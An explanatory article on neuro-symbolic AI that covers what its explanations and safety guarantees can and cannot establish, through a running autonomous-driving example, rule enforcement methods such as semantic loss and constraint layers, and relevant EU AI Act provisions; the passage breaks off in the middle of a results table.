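# Explainability and safety guarantees in neuro-symbolic AI systems

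## What is a neuro-symbolic system, and what do "explanation" and "guarantee" mean for one?

A neuro-symbolic system is an artificial intelligence system that uses both a neural network and explicit symbolic reasoning to produce its output. Typically, the network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into a few named symbols, and a reasoning component applies written rules to those symbols to reach a conclusion. Researchers also write "neurosymbolic" or "neural-symbolic", and often shorten the name to NeSy. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a short overview of the field, traces the idea's roots to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which predates artificial intelligence as a discipline. Advocates recommend these systems especially for high-stakes uses, arguing that people can read the rules and software can enforce them.

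A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Developers train it on examples with known answers, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters towards values that reproduce those answers. In a network trained to detect red traffic lights, the parameters come to capture whatever pattern separates images that contain one from images that do not, without anyone specifying that pattern. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes what the network learns as continuous, distributed representations that generalise by interpolation, which roughly means that a new image gets an answer close to the answers for similar images in training. This copes well with noise and partial information, but Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list six limits of purely neural models, among them opacity and the lack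 of guarantees. People cannot readily tell how a network reached a particular prediction. Because the network computes a probability for every possible outcome, nothing in it excludes an outcome that breaks a constraint. Performance also drops, sometimes badly, when conditions differ from those in the training data.

Symbolic reasoning applies explicit rules to discrete symbols to derive conclusions. From "if there is a red light, stop" and "there is a red light", the conclusion "stop" follows every time, and a person can check the step. A program called a solver can also check every case that a set of rules allows, so it can prove properties of the rules as a whole. Symbolic methods are weak mostly where neural ones are strong. They are brittle when information is incomplete, as *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, and the computation becomes intractable in complex, open-ended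 environments. They also struggle with raw data. Belle and Marcus give the example of a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which allows 2^256 different patterns. Nobody can write the rule that picks out the patterns showing a pedestrian.

### The common design

Most of the research on guarantees and explanations concerns one division of labour between the two parts, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, set out in detail:

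input → concept extractor → concepts → inference layer → output

The concept extractor is a neural network that maps raw input, such as a camera image, to concepts, which are named symbols such as "red light" or "pedestrian". It usually assigns each concept a probability. The inference layer is the symbolic component, which derives the output from the concepts using prior knowledge, a set of rules that the designers supply in advance as a logical formula, K.

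The rules apply to concepts because nobody can state them over pixels, so the network has to map pixels to concepts. Labelling every concept in every training image by hand is expensive, so the training data usually contain only the images and the correct final outputs. The network therefore gets feedback on whether its answer was right, but not on whether it was right for the intended reason.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the design with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images for autonomous driving. The system must decide whether the car may proceed. The only rule in K is that the car must stop if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present. Suppose that for one image the extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The green light probability doesn't affect the result because the rule doesn't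 involve green lights. If the other two concepts are independent, there are four combinations to consider.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Output that K allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92. The quicker route is to take the one case in which the car may go and subtract it from 1:

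P(stop) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

The general formula does the same thing for any rule and any number of concepts. Write x for the input, c for a combination of concept values and y for the output. Then

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) × Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and y together satisfy K

The probability of an output is the total probability of all the concept combinations consistent with it. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of the possible outputs add up to 1. In the driving example, each combination allows exactly one output, so the output probabilities already add up to 1 (0.92 + 0.08), and Z is 1.

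The driving example assumes independence, but neuro-symbolic systems don't have to. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call it a modelling choice and point to several systems whose concepts can depend directly on one another. The choice makes little difference in this example. P(stop) would be 0.9 if pedestrians only appeared with red lights, and 1 if the two overlapped as rarely as their probabilities allow.

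The length of the sum is a more serious practical problem. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2^k combinations, so thirty concepts give more than a billion. Many systems therefore compile K into a compact data structure that avoids listing every combination, but in the worst case that structure also grows exponentially.

The formula is a special case of the definition in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025), which describes neurosymbolic inference as an integral over the product of a logic function and a belief function. The logic function selects the combinations that count, and the belief function, usually computed by a neural network, gives each of them a weight. In the driving example, the logic function is the yes-or-no test against K and the belief function is the probability column of the table. De Smet and De Raedt express 26 existing systems in this form, including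 some based on fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree.

The main architectures all give the same answer as ordinary logic when the extractor is certain about every concept, but they can disagree when it is uncertain, even under the same K. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for a red light and 0.4 for a pedestrian, the formula would give P(stop) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car would stop. Some well-known designs first choose the most probable combination of concepts and then apply the rule. They would let the car go, because that combination is "neither", at 0.36. Both answers comply with K in a reasonable sense, so knowing that a system obeys its rules is not enough to predict what it will do.

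### Other ways of joining the parts

The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six patterns of integration, though some arrangements fit none of them neatly. Three alternatives to the common design come up often enough to need describing.

Developers can choose to use the rules only during training, by adding a penalty whenever the network puts probability on outputs that break them. The trained network then answers without K. This takes little compute, but the network's answers can still break the rules.

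A neural network can also guide a symbolic search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaProof, the network suggests which move or proof step to try, and an explicit representation of the game or proof determines what is allowed. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, observe that of the two directions of communication, such systems can have one without the other. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma.

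Finally, a language model can translate a problem from ordinary language into logical formulas and call a solver to compute the answer. Errors can still come from the translation or the choice of tool.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Chiatti and colleagues accept any computer program as the symbolic part. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, exclude tool use unless the model produces something like a query, program or proof that an explicit procedure then runs or checks. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

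The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Under a broad definition, the field can claim the successes of the Alpha systems. But those successes are weak evidence about the driving example, because a Go position is already made of symbols, so no network has to recognise the stones in a photograph before the rules can be applied.

### What the words mean

Chiatti and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability together, as people's ability to inspect a system's internal processes or to receive an explanation of its outcomes, but it helps to distinguish the two. A system is interpretable if a person can follow the steps by which it gets from input to output. An explanation is an account, for a person, of why the system produced a particular output, such as "Stop, because there is a red light." A separate method can supply explanations for a system that is not interpretable.

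An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be readable, plausible or even useful without being faithful. For example, NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT translate a neural network's representations into logical rules that people can inspect and sometimes execute. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such rules often approximate the network's decision boundaries rather than describe its internal computation. That may be good enough for some audits, but the rules can still be wrong about the particular input someone is asking about.

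In the common design, an explanation is usually faithful only to the symbolic component. Marra and colleagues note that an explanation drawn from the inference layer is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not by itself account for how the neural component produced its symbols. For example, "Stop, because the probability of a red light was 0.9" correctly reports what the inference layer did, but it doesn't explain why the extractor output 0.9, which depends on the network's parameters. The same gap can occur inside a single reasoning step. NLProlog builds proofs out of readable steps, but it matches terms within each step using an opaque neural similarity measure.

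A guarantee is a proof that a system meets a specification, under stated assumptions and within a stated scope. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. For the driving system, one could prove that the output is "stop" whenever the concept values entering the inference layer include a red light or a pedestrian. The proof consists of checking the four rows of the table. It assumes that the code implements K correctly and that each concept has a definite value, and its scope is the inference layer. The guarantee holds for every input image, but it does not establish that the concept values match what is on the street.

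By this definition, a test score is not a guarantee, however good it is, because it covers only the cases in the test. A training penalty is not a guarantee either, since it makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Mättas and colleagues also warn against reading too much into existing proofs: "Guarantees are property- and assumption-scoped, not global safety claims."

### Three questions that people run together

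Suppose the dashcam image shows a pedestrian crossing the road and no traffic light, but the extractor outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". P(stop) is 0.92, and the car stops. Anyone checking the decision would approve it, because stopping for a pedestrian is correct and K requires it. But the pedestrian triggered the "red light" concept. The explanation "stop, because there is a red light" faithfully describes the inference layer's computation but is false about the road.

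In this example, the output obeys the rules and the explanation matches the computation, at least in the symbolic half, but the concepts do not match their names. Marconato and colleagues call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut. It can arise because training does not penalize the network for confusing pedestrians with red lights when both lead to "stop".

The verdicts can differ in other ways. A network whose rules were applied only as a penalty during training might recognise a red light correctly and still output "go", which breaks the rule. Another system might get both the concepts and the rules right, while its developers explain it with a simplified set of rules that was fitted afterwards and plays no part in its decisions.

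Each question also requires a different kind of evidence. A solver can often determine whether outputs obey K without using any images, because this is a question of logic. Whether "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians is an empirical question, which requires comparing the extractor's outputs with images whose contents are known. The faithfulness of an explanation depends on the system's internal workings, so good behaviour alone cannot establish it. A proof that outputs obey K does not answer the other two questions.

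### The claim under test

Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic approaches "the most promising path" to AI that can recognise patterns and reason reliably, especially where an application needs "structured knowledge, explainability, and trustworthiness". Chiatti and colleagues present their four RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) as "a unified blueprint for building reliable, explainable, and compositional industrial AI pipelines". The strongest version of this claim is that neuro-symbolic systems are safe and explainable by design.

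Neither paper makes quite so strong a claim. Belle and Marcus deny that the approach is "a magic solution for trustworthiness", and they concede that a network's outputs may not conform to the knowledge built into its training objective after training. Chiatti and colleagues rate assurances as the hardest of their four dimensions for the systems that industry runs.

Belle and Marcus also make an argument about capability, citing studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at carrying out procedures exactly. Such evidence becomes outdated quickly, but their argument about explanations and guarantees doesn't depend on it. Even if a network made no mistakes on any test, it would still lack a proof, and people still couldn't interpret its parameters.

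Marra and colleagues state the claim most precisely. They say that neuro-symbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning is of limited complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic components. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues say that interpretability depends on correct grounding, which means that each concept inside the system is linked to the thing in the world that its name refers to. In the driving example, the reasoning fits into four rows, so the condition on complexity is easy to meet. The condition on meaning concerns the extractor, and checking K cannot show whether it holds.

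## What safety properties can a neuro-symbolic system be required to have?

A guarantee needs a specification, and engineers write several kinds. Chiatti and colleagues mention requirements that a system never enter an unsafe state, that it reach a desired state within a given time, and that it always reach one of a set of target states from given starting conditions. Other requirements concern a single output, the chance of failure, small changes to the input, or the concepts themselves. It helps to identify whether each requirement is about inputs, concepts, outputs or whole sequences of states. A proof covers only what is in the specification, and anything else that matters has to be assumed.

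*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification as a proof that a property holds for all possible inputs. Most of the statements below therefore begin with "for every" or "always".

### Rules on a single output

The simplest requirement is that every output obeys K. In the driving example:

for every input x: y = stop if and only if c_red or c_ped

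Here c_red and c_ped are the values the extractor gives to "red light" and "pedestrian" for the image x. In practice the extractor supplies probabilities, so the exact requirement is that the system gives zero probability to any combination of concept values and output that violates K. The formula for p(y | x; K) meets this requirement because it sums only over the concept values that satisfy K together with the output.

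This is a property of concepts and outputs. The engineers have to assume that the code implements K, and they have to choose how to turn a probability into an action. For example, they might have the car stop when P(stop) is above 0.5, a threshold that K doesn't specify.

### Requirements over time

A car makes many decisions in a row, and obeying K at each of them does not settle where the car ends up. For requirements on whole sequences of states, engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The basic safety requirement is

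always not unsafe, written G ¬unsafe

A state might record the car's position and speed, and the positions of nearby people. The engineers could call a state unsafe if the car is moving and a pedestrian is less than a metre in front of it. The requirement then holds for a sequence of states if none of them is unsafe.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The extractor recognises the pedestrian immediately, and the system outputs "stop" in that frame and every later one. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second every second, so the car needs nearly 14 metres to stop. The system has obeyed K throughout, but the car has still entered an unsafe state.

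A proof of "always not unsafe" therefore needs a model of how one state leads to the next, including the brakes, the road surface and what pedestrians might do. If pedestrians in the model can step out at any distance, no controller can keep a moving car safe. The engineers have to assume that people keep some minimum distance, or cap the speed. Even a cap of 42 km/h only protects people who step out at least about 10 metres ahead.

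Guo and colleagues argue that catastrophic states should be unreachable regardless of the input distribution. Marra and colleagues are more cautious. They discuss shields, which check an agent's proposed actions and block or replace unsafe ones, and note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. They add that reasoning over longer horizons can make the computation much harder. The braking example supports this more cautious view.

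A parked car satisfies "always not unsafe" perfectly. To rule out that solution, engineers add a requirement to make progress, for example:

always: if the road stays clear for 5 seconds, the car moves within those 5 seconds

Chiatti and colleagues class deadlines of this kind as performance requirements. They use "reliability" to mean that the system always reaches a target set from given starting conditions, for example that a car at the stop line always gets across the junction. This is harder to monitor than a deadline, which a recording can show the car has missed, because no finite recording can prove that the car will never cross later. A proof that the car gets across also has to assume that the pedestrians eventually leave a gap. If they never do, the car cannot satisfy both this requirement and the safety requirement.

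### A bound on the probability of failure

Where a requirement cannot hold without exception, engineers can instead limit how often it fails:

P(failure) ≤ ε

In the driving example, a failure could be a decision to go when a pedestrian or a red light is present, and ε could be one in a million. The bound applies to a distribution of inputs or of whole journeys, so it assumes that people use the car on roads like those used for the estimate. The unit also matters, because a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. A bound of one in a million per decision guarantees only that the chance of at least one failure in an hour is at most 3.6 per cent.

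The system's internal probabilities do not provide a bound of this sort. P(stop) = 0.92 does not mean that the car is right 92 per cent of the time. Marra and colleagues point out that forcing a network's output to lie between 0 and 1 does not ensure that the network's calculations follow the rules of probability. For example, if two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14, but a generic network can learn to output a different number.

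Certified probability bounds can cause the same confusion. Some inference methods, such as ApproxDPNL, stop the calculation early and return bounds that provably contain the exact output probability. A certificate that P(stop) lies between 0.91 and 0.93 bounds the sum over concept combinations, not the chance of hitting someone.

### Robustness to small changes

A system is robust around an input x if nearby inputs get the same output:

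for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ: y(x′) = y(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two images, such as the largest change in any one pixel. For the driving system, the requirement might be that changing pixel brightness by less than one per cent never turns "stop" into "go". This property concerns inputs and outputs, usually for one image at a time. Proving it requires analysing the network itself, which is a separate problem from checking K.

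The robustness requirement assumes that the chosen distance captures the changes people care about. Fog can alter every pixel by far more than one per cent while leaving the scene clear to a human driver. The requirement also assumes that the original output is correct. If the system outputs "go" for an image with a pedestrian in it, robustness only ensures that it makes the same mistake on every neighbouring image.

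In a neuro-symbolic system, the output can be robust while the concepts are not. In the running example, the extractor gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Suppose a tiny change to the image moves these to 0.1 and 0.9. P(stop) becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, almost the same as before, and the car still stops. But the main reason for stopping has changed from a red light to a pedestrian, although nothing on the road has changed. Stable explanations therefore require the concepts to be robust too.

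### Correct concepts, and the step from symbols to the road

The remaining requirement is that the concepts match what is there:

for every x from the roads where people use the system: c(x) = c*(x)

Here c(x) denotes the extractor's concept values and c*(x) the true ones, so "pedestrian" must be true exactly when there is a pedestrian. This statement links inputs and concepts to the world, and a solver cannot check it because nobody has a formula for c*.

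Some systems avoid this difficulty. Guo and colleagues give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that must always command a turn when another aircraft comes within a set radius. If the system receives the distance to the other aircraft as a number, engineers can write this requirement directly in terms of the inputs. A camera image contains no number that stands for "pedestrian", so a proof about the driving system can only assume that it identifies such concepts correctly. The evidence for that assumption is an error rate on labelled images.

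Take a dashcam image of a pedestrian in poor light, with no traffic light in view. The extractor outputs 0.1 for a red light and 0.1 for a pedestrian, so

P(stop) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

and the car goes. Over the symbols, the rule holds. The most probable combination is "neither", at 0.81, and "go" is the output that K allows for it. On the road, the car has driven at a pedestrian and broken the rule. A monitor that compares the concepts with the output would record no violation.

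The engineers could lower the threshold for P(stop) to 0.1. The car would then stop for this pedestrian, but also on many clear roads. And if the extractor gave 0.04 for each concept, P(stop) would be about 0.08 and the car would still not stop.

A system with definite concept values that obeys K goes when it should have stopped if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present and the extractor reports neither. The failure rate on the road is therefore the extractor's rate of such misses. Proving that the outputs obey K does not reduce this rate, but it does show engineers that these failures can only come from the extractor.

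A car can stop when it should even if its concepts are wrong. For example, it still stops if it classifies a pedestrian as a "red light". Evidence that the car stops when it should is therefore not evidence that its concepts are right.

When nobody can certify the whole system, Marra and colleagues suggest falling back on probability bounds, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that hold only under specified operating conditions. For the driving system, those conditions might be daylight and dry roads. Establishing when guarantees on components extend to the whole system is, in their view, an open research challenge.

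### The specification gap

Even if the concepts are perfect, K may be the wrong rule. Marra and colleagues point out that a proof shows that a system meets users' requirements only if the formal specification captures those requirements faithfully. Otherwise, a system can provably meet its specification and still not do what people wanted, a problem known as the specification gap. This differs from the missed pedestrian case, where the rule was fine but the symbols were wrong. The two problems need separate fixes, such as better rules for the specification and better training images for the extractor.

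K has many such gaps. It requires the car to stop if a pedestrian is present, which, read literally, includes someone standing on the pavement. It keeps the car at a red light while a police officer waves the traffic through. It lets the car drive into a flooded road because its rules cover only pedestrians and red lights. In each case, a solver would confirm that the system obeys K. Designers can add a rule for each case they think of, but Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system perform worse.

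Traffic law looks like a good source of better rules, since legislators have already written it down. In May 2026, Ignite by Forvia Hella, a vehicle software venture, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung subsidiary, announced a project to translate laws written for people into machine-readable rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*. RDFox, a database with a built-in reasoning engine, then compares what the car does with those rules. The software is based on simulation.

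According to Computer Weekly, only the reasoning engine exists so far, and other industries such as finance and healthcare already use it. The developers say that manufacturers will be able to generate "deterministic evidence" of safe and compliant behaviour for European type approval, the process by which authorities clear a vehicle model for sale, and will do less manual coding of rules for each market. Computer Weekly reports no test results, no count of the laws translated and no approval that relied on such evidence.

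"Deterministic" means that the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict, even if a rule is wrong. The chief executive of Oxford Semantic Technologies says that the method shows exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way. That could be true where the rules determine the action. If a neural network selects the action and the rules only check the record, the method shows whether the action was compliant but not why the network selected it. In both cases, the rules depend on the car's perception system for a description of the road.

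The translation is probably the hardest part to verify. British law, for example, makes it an offence to drive "without due care and attention". Courts decide what that means case by case, but a machine-readable version needs someone to choose thresholds for speed, distance and visibility. A solver can check the resulting rules for contradictions, but not whether they match the statute's meaning. The attempt may still be worthwhile, because people can criticise thresholds that are written down.

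### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These are systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and systems that are products covered by its Annex I or safety components of such products. None of the three articles most relevant to guarantees and explanations requires a formal guarantee.

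*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission online text) requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this resilience with backups or fail-safe plans. The article covers inputs designed to make a model fail under cybersecurity, so its "robustness" is not the mathematical property defined above. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions.

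The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the developer has "tested and validated" the system. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The article does not require a proof, though one could support the developer's claims.

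*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The wording does not require an account of how a neural network computed its concepts, so an explanation taken from the inference layer might well be enough. The right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that this infrastructure includes the management and operation of road traffic.

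The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so that article applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

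One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which could define "appropriate" more precisely. Developers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one such standard has appeared, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Guo and colleagues criticise existing management standards for checking whether an organisation has procedures for handling risk but not whether its system's decisions are correct. The same objection seems to apply to a quality management standard.

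The driving system itself would largely fall outside these articles. Section B of Annex I covers products with their own approval regimes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists two- and three-wheel vehicles among them, and cars are also covered. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to such products, and Articles 13, 15 and 86 are not among them. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same list. The high-risk requirements can still affect cars indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain rules for vehicles.

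## How can a neural network's outputs be made to obey rules?

Engineers know better how to make every output obey K than how to meet the other requirements. They can treat a rule as a soft constraint, by penalising violations during training, or as a hard constraint, by designing the architecture so that no output can break it. Marra and colleagues stress this difference. A penalty lets training trade obedience for a better fit to the data, so the trained network may sometimes break a rule.

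### How often networks break rules

Without either kind of constraint, networks can break rules in most of their predictions. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured this in *ROAD-R*, using 22 videos of street scenes, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a set of 41, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "red traffic light". The researchers wrote 243 rules about these labels, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. They then trained six detectors, all state of the art at the time, without the rules. Between 90 and 99 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule, depending on the score required to assign a label. All six detectors sometimes labelled a light both red and green. Higher accuracy did not mean fewer violations.

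The detectors were probably better than the headline figure suggests. Two of the rules require every box to contain an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. A box with no labels breaks exactly those two rules, and most predictions broke about two. At high thresholds, many violations are therefore likely to be missing labels rather than contradictions. Contradictions are still a serious problem, for example when a car detects a light as both red and green.

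### Semantic loss

The best-known penalty is the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) derived in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. In the common design, it takes the total probability of the concept combinations that K allows with the correct output, and converts it into a penalty:

semantic loss = −ln Σ p(c | x), summed over every c for which c and the correct output y together satisfy K

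In the driving example, with probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the sum for "stop" is 0.92 and the loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.083. If the correct output were "go", the loss would be −ln 0.08 = 2.53.

During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each probability changed slightly. Here, raising the red light probability by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.009, while raising the pedestrian probability by 0.01 would lower it by 0.001. The algorithm therefore adjusts the parameters mainly to make "red light" more probable. Developers multiply the semantic loss by a weight they choose and add it to an ordinary loss that measures accuracy.

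Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other function satisfies their list of axioms. One axiom is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. It follows that logically equivalent rules always produce the same loss.

Developers also use the semantic loss to learn from unlabelled data, since a rule such as "exactly one digit is correct" applies to every image. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. Most of that gain did not depend on logic, since a simpler penalty on indecisive predictions reached 96.3 per cent.

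### Fuzzy logic

Logic Tensor Networks turn K into a penalty by a different route. They use fuzzy logic, with degrees of truth from 0 to 1, and replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. In the default version, "a and b" has the truth value a × b, and "a or b" has the value a + b − a × b. For "red light or pedestrian" this gives

0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.92

The penalty when the correct output is "stop" is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. This matches the probability calculated earlier, but the match depends on how someone writes the rule. "Red light, or no red light and a pedestrian" means exactly the same in ordinary logic. Its fuzzy value is

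0.9 + 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.902

The choice of arithmetic also affects training. The Gödel version of "or" takes the larger value, 0.9. The Łukasiewicz version adds the two values and caps the result at 1, so the penalty disappears and training gets no signal from this image. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with the rule that exactly one digit is correct. One of the two fuzzy encodings they tried was always equal to 1, and the other stayed so close to 1 that they could not train with it.

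Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over all concept combinations. Marconato and colleagues note that this can make it more efficient, but that training tends to get stuck more easily at poor solutions.

### Why penalties leave violations possible

In one version of the driving system, a network trained with the semantic loss outputs separate scores for "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop". The network doesn't use K after training, so it could give 0.9 to "red light" and 0.3 to "stop" on a new image. Even if training reduced the semantic loss to zero, that would only show that the network obeys K on the training images.

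After training, Logic Tensor Networks pick the most probable combination of concepts and then the output that best satisfies K. This always works with the simple driving rule, because every combination has a legal output. But if K also includes the rule that a light cannot be both red and green, and the extractor gives 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, the most probable combination is "both", at 0.42. That combination breaks K whether the output is "stop" or "go".

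Experiments support this. Giunchiglia and colleagues retrained their six detectors with fuzzy penalties, using three versions of the arithmetic and three weights. Accuracy usually improved, but the number of predictions that broke the rules never fell significantly. The semantic loss did much better on a different task, in which a network had to find the shortest path through a grid of 4 by 4 points. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7 to 70 per cent, which still left 30 per cent invalid.

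### Layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability

DeepProbLog, a programming language introduced in 2018, enforces K in the inference layer. Engineers write K as a logic program, and a neural network supplies the probabilities of the basic facts. The program uses these to compute p(y | x; K). A standard test task is to add two handwritten digits. However badly the network classifies the digits, the system can never output 19, because no two digits sum to 19.

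The driving rule excludes much less. It allows "stop" for some combinations of concepts and "go" for others, so the system could give either output for any image. DeepProbLog guarantees only that the case "red light and go" contributes nothing to the result.

The semantic probabilistic layer, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaces the last layer of an ordinary network. It applies rules directly to the labels that the network predicts:

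p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c_K(x, y) / Z(x)

Here y is a whole set of labels, and q is the probability the network would give it without the rules. The factor c_K is 1 if the labels obey K and 0 if they break it. Z(x) is the total probability of the label sets that obey K, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. If red has probability 0.7 and green 0.6, and we assume for simplicity that the two are independent, the calculation is as follows.

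| Labels | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0.42 | 0 |
| red only | 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48 |
| green only | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31 |
| neither | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.58 = 0.21 |

Any set of labels that breaks the rule K is guaranteed to have probability zero for every input, as long as K allows at least one set for that input. The guarantee applies to whole sets of labels, so engineers can lose it by choosing labels one at a time. For example, suppose K requires a light to be exactly one of red, amber and green, and each has a probability of one third. A program that keeps only labels with a probability above 0.5 would keep none, which breaks K. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by searching for the most probable set of labels.

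Enforcement can also hide a fault. If the network gave 0.99 to both red and green, the layer would still return a legal answer, with a probability of about 0.5 for each colour alone. The only sign of trouble would be a Z(x) of 0.02. Engineers who enforce a rule therefore have good reason to record Z(x) as well as the output.

### Layers that correct the output

Another approach is to correct the network's prediction so that it obeys K. CCN+ does this inside the network, with a constraint layer based on fuzzy logic. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "stop". Under the rule "if there is a red light, stop", the "stop" score must be at least as high as the "red light" score, so a layer of this type raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. K also includes the rule that the car stops only if a red light or a pedestrian is present, so the "stop" score cannot exceed the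 higher of the other two. If the scores were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the layer would lower "stop" from 0.7 to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected labels always obey K.

CCN, the predecessor of CCN+, required every rule to contain at least one positive label. This excluded the 214 of 243 ROAD-R rules that only forbid two labels from occurring together. Marconato and colleagues report that CCN+ makes all outputs comply with K.

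Giunchiglia and colleagues instead used a solver to replace each prediction that broke a rule with the rule-abiding prediction that changed the fewest labels. Every output then obeyed all 243 rules, but accuracy fell slightly for all six detectors, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a 100-point scale under the more lenient of two measures. One reason may be that the smallest change is often ambiguous. If a detector labels a light both red and green, deleting either label is a single change, but deleting "red" leaves the car with a green light.

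The researchers then added a weighting that discouraged changes to labels the detector usually gets right. Accuracy never fell with this weighting, but it barely rose. The best detector combined a fuzzy penalty during training with a solver afterwards, and scored 31.8, compared with 30.8 for the same detector without rules. Almost all of that gain came from the penalty, while compliance with the rules came entirely from the solver.

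A correction layer guarantees that the final labels obey K, but it may change the wrong label to achieve this. It also leaves incorrect labels unchanged if they already obey K.

### Does enforcement cost accuracy?

Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with networks trained with penalties. One task was to find paths in the same small grid. Another was to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others. The hardest was to find the easiest route across a 12-by-12 map from the computer game Warcraft II. The table gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rules and the percentage that were exactly right.

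| Task | Method | Obeys the rules | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | no rules | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| | semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 |
| | semantic loss with an entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 |
| | semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 |
| Sushi rankings | no rules | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| | semantic loss | 69.8 | 15.0 |
| | semantic loss with an entropy term | 96.0 | 18.2 |
| | semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 20.8 |
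| Warcraft routes | no rules | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| | semantic loss | 61.2 | 59.4 |
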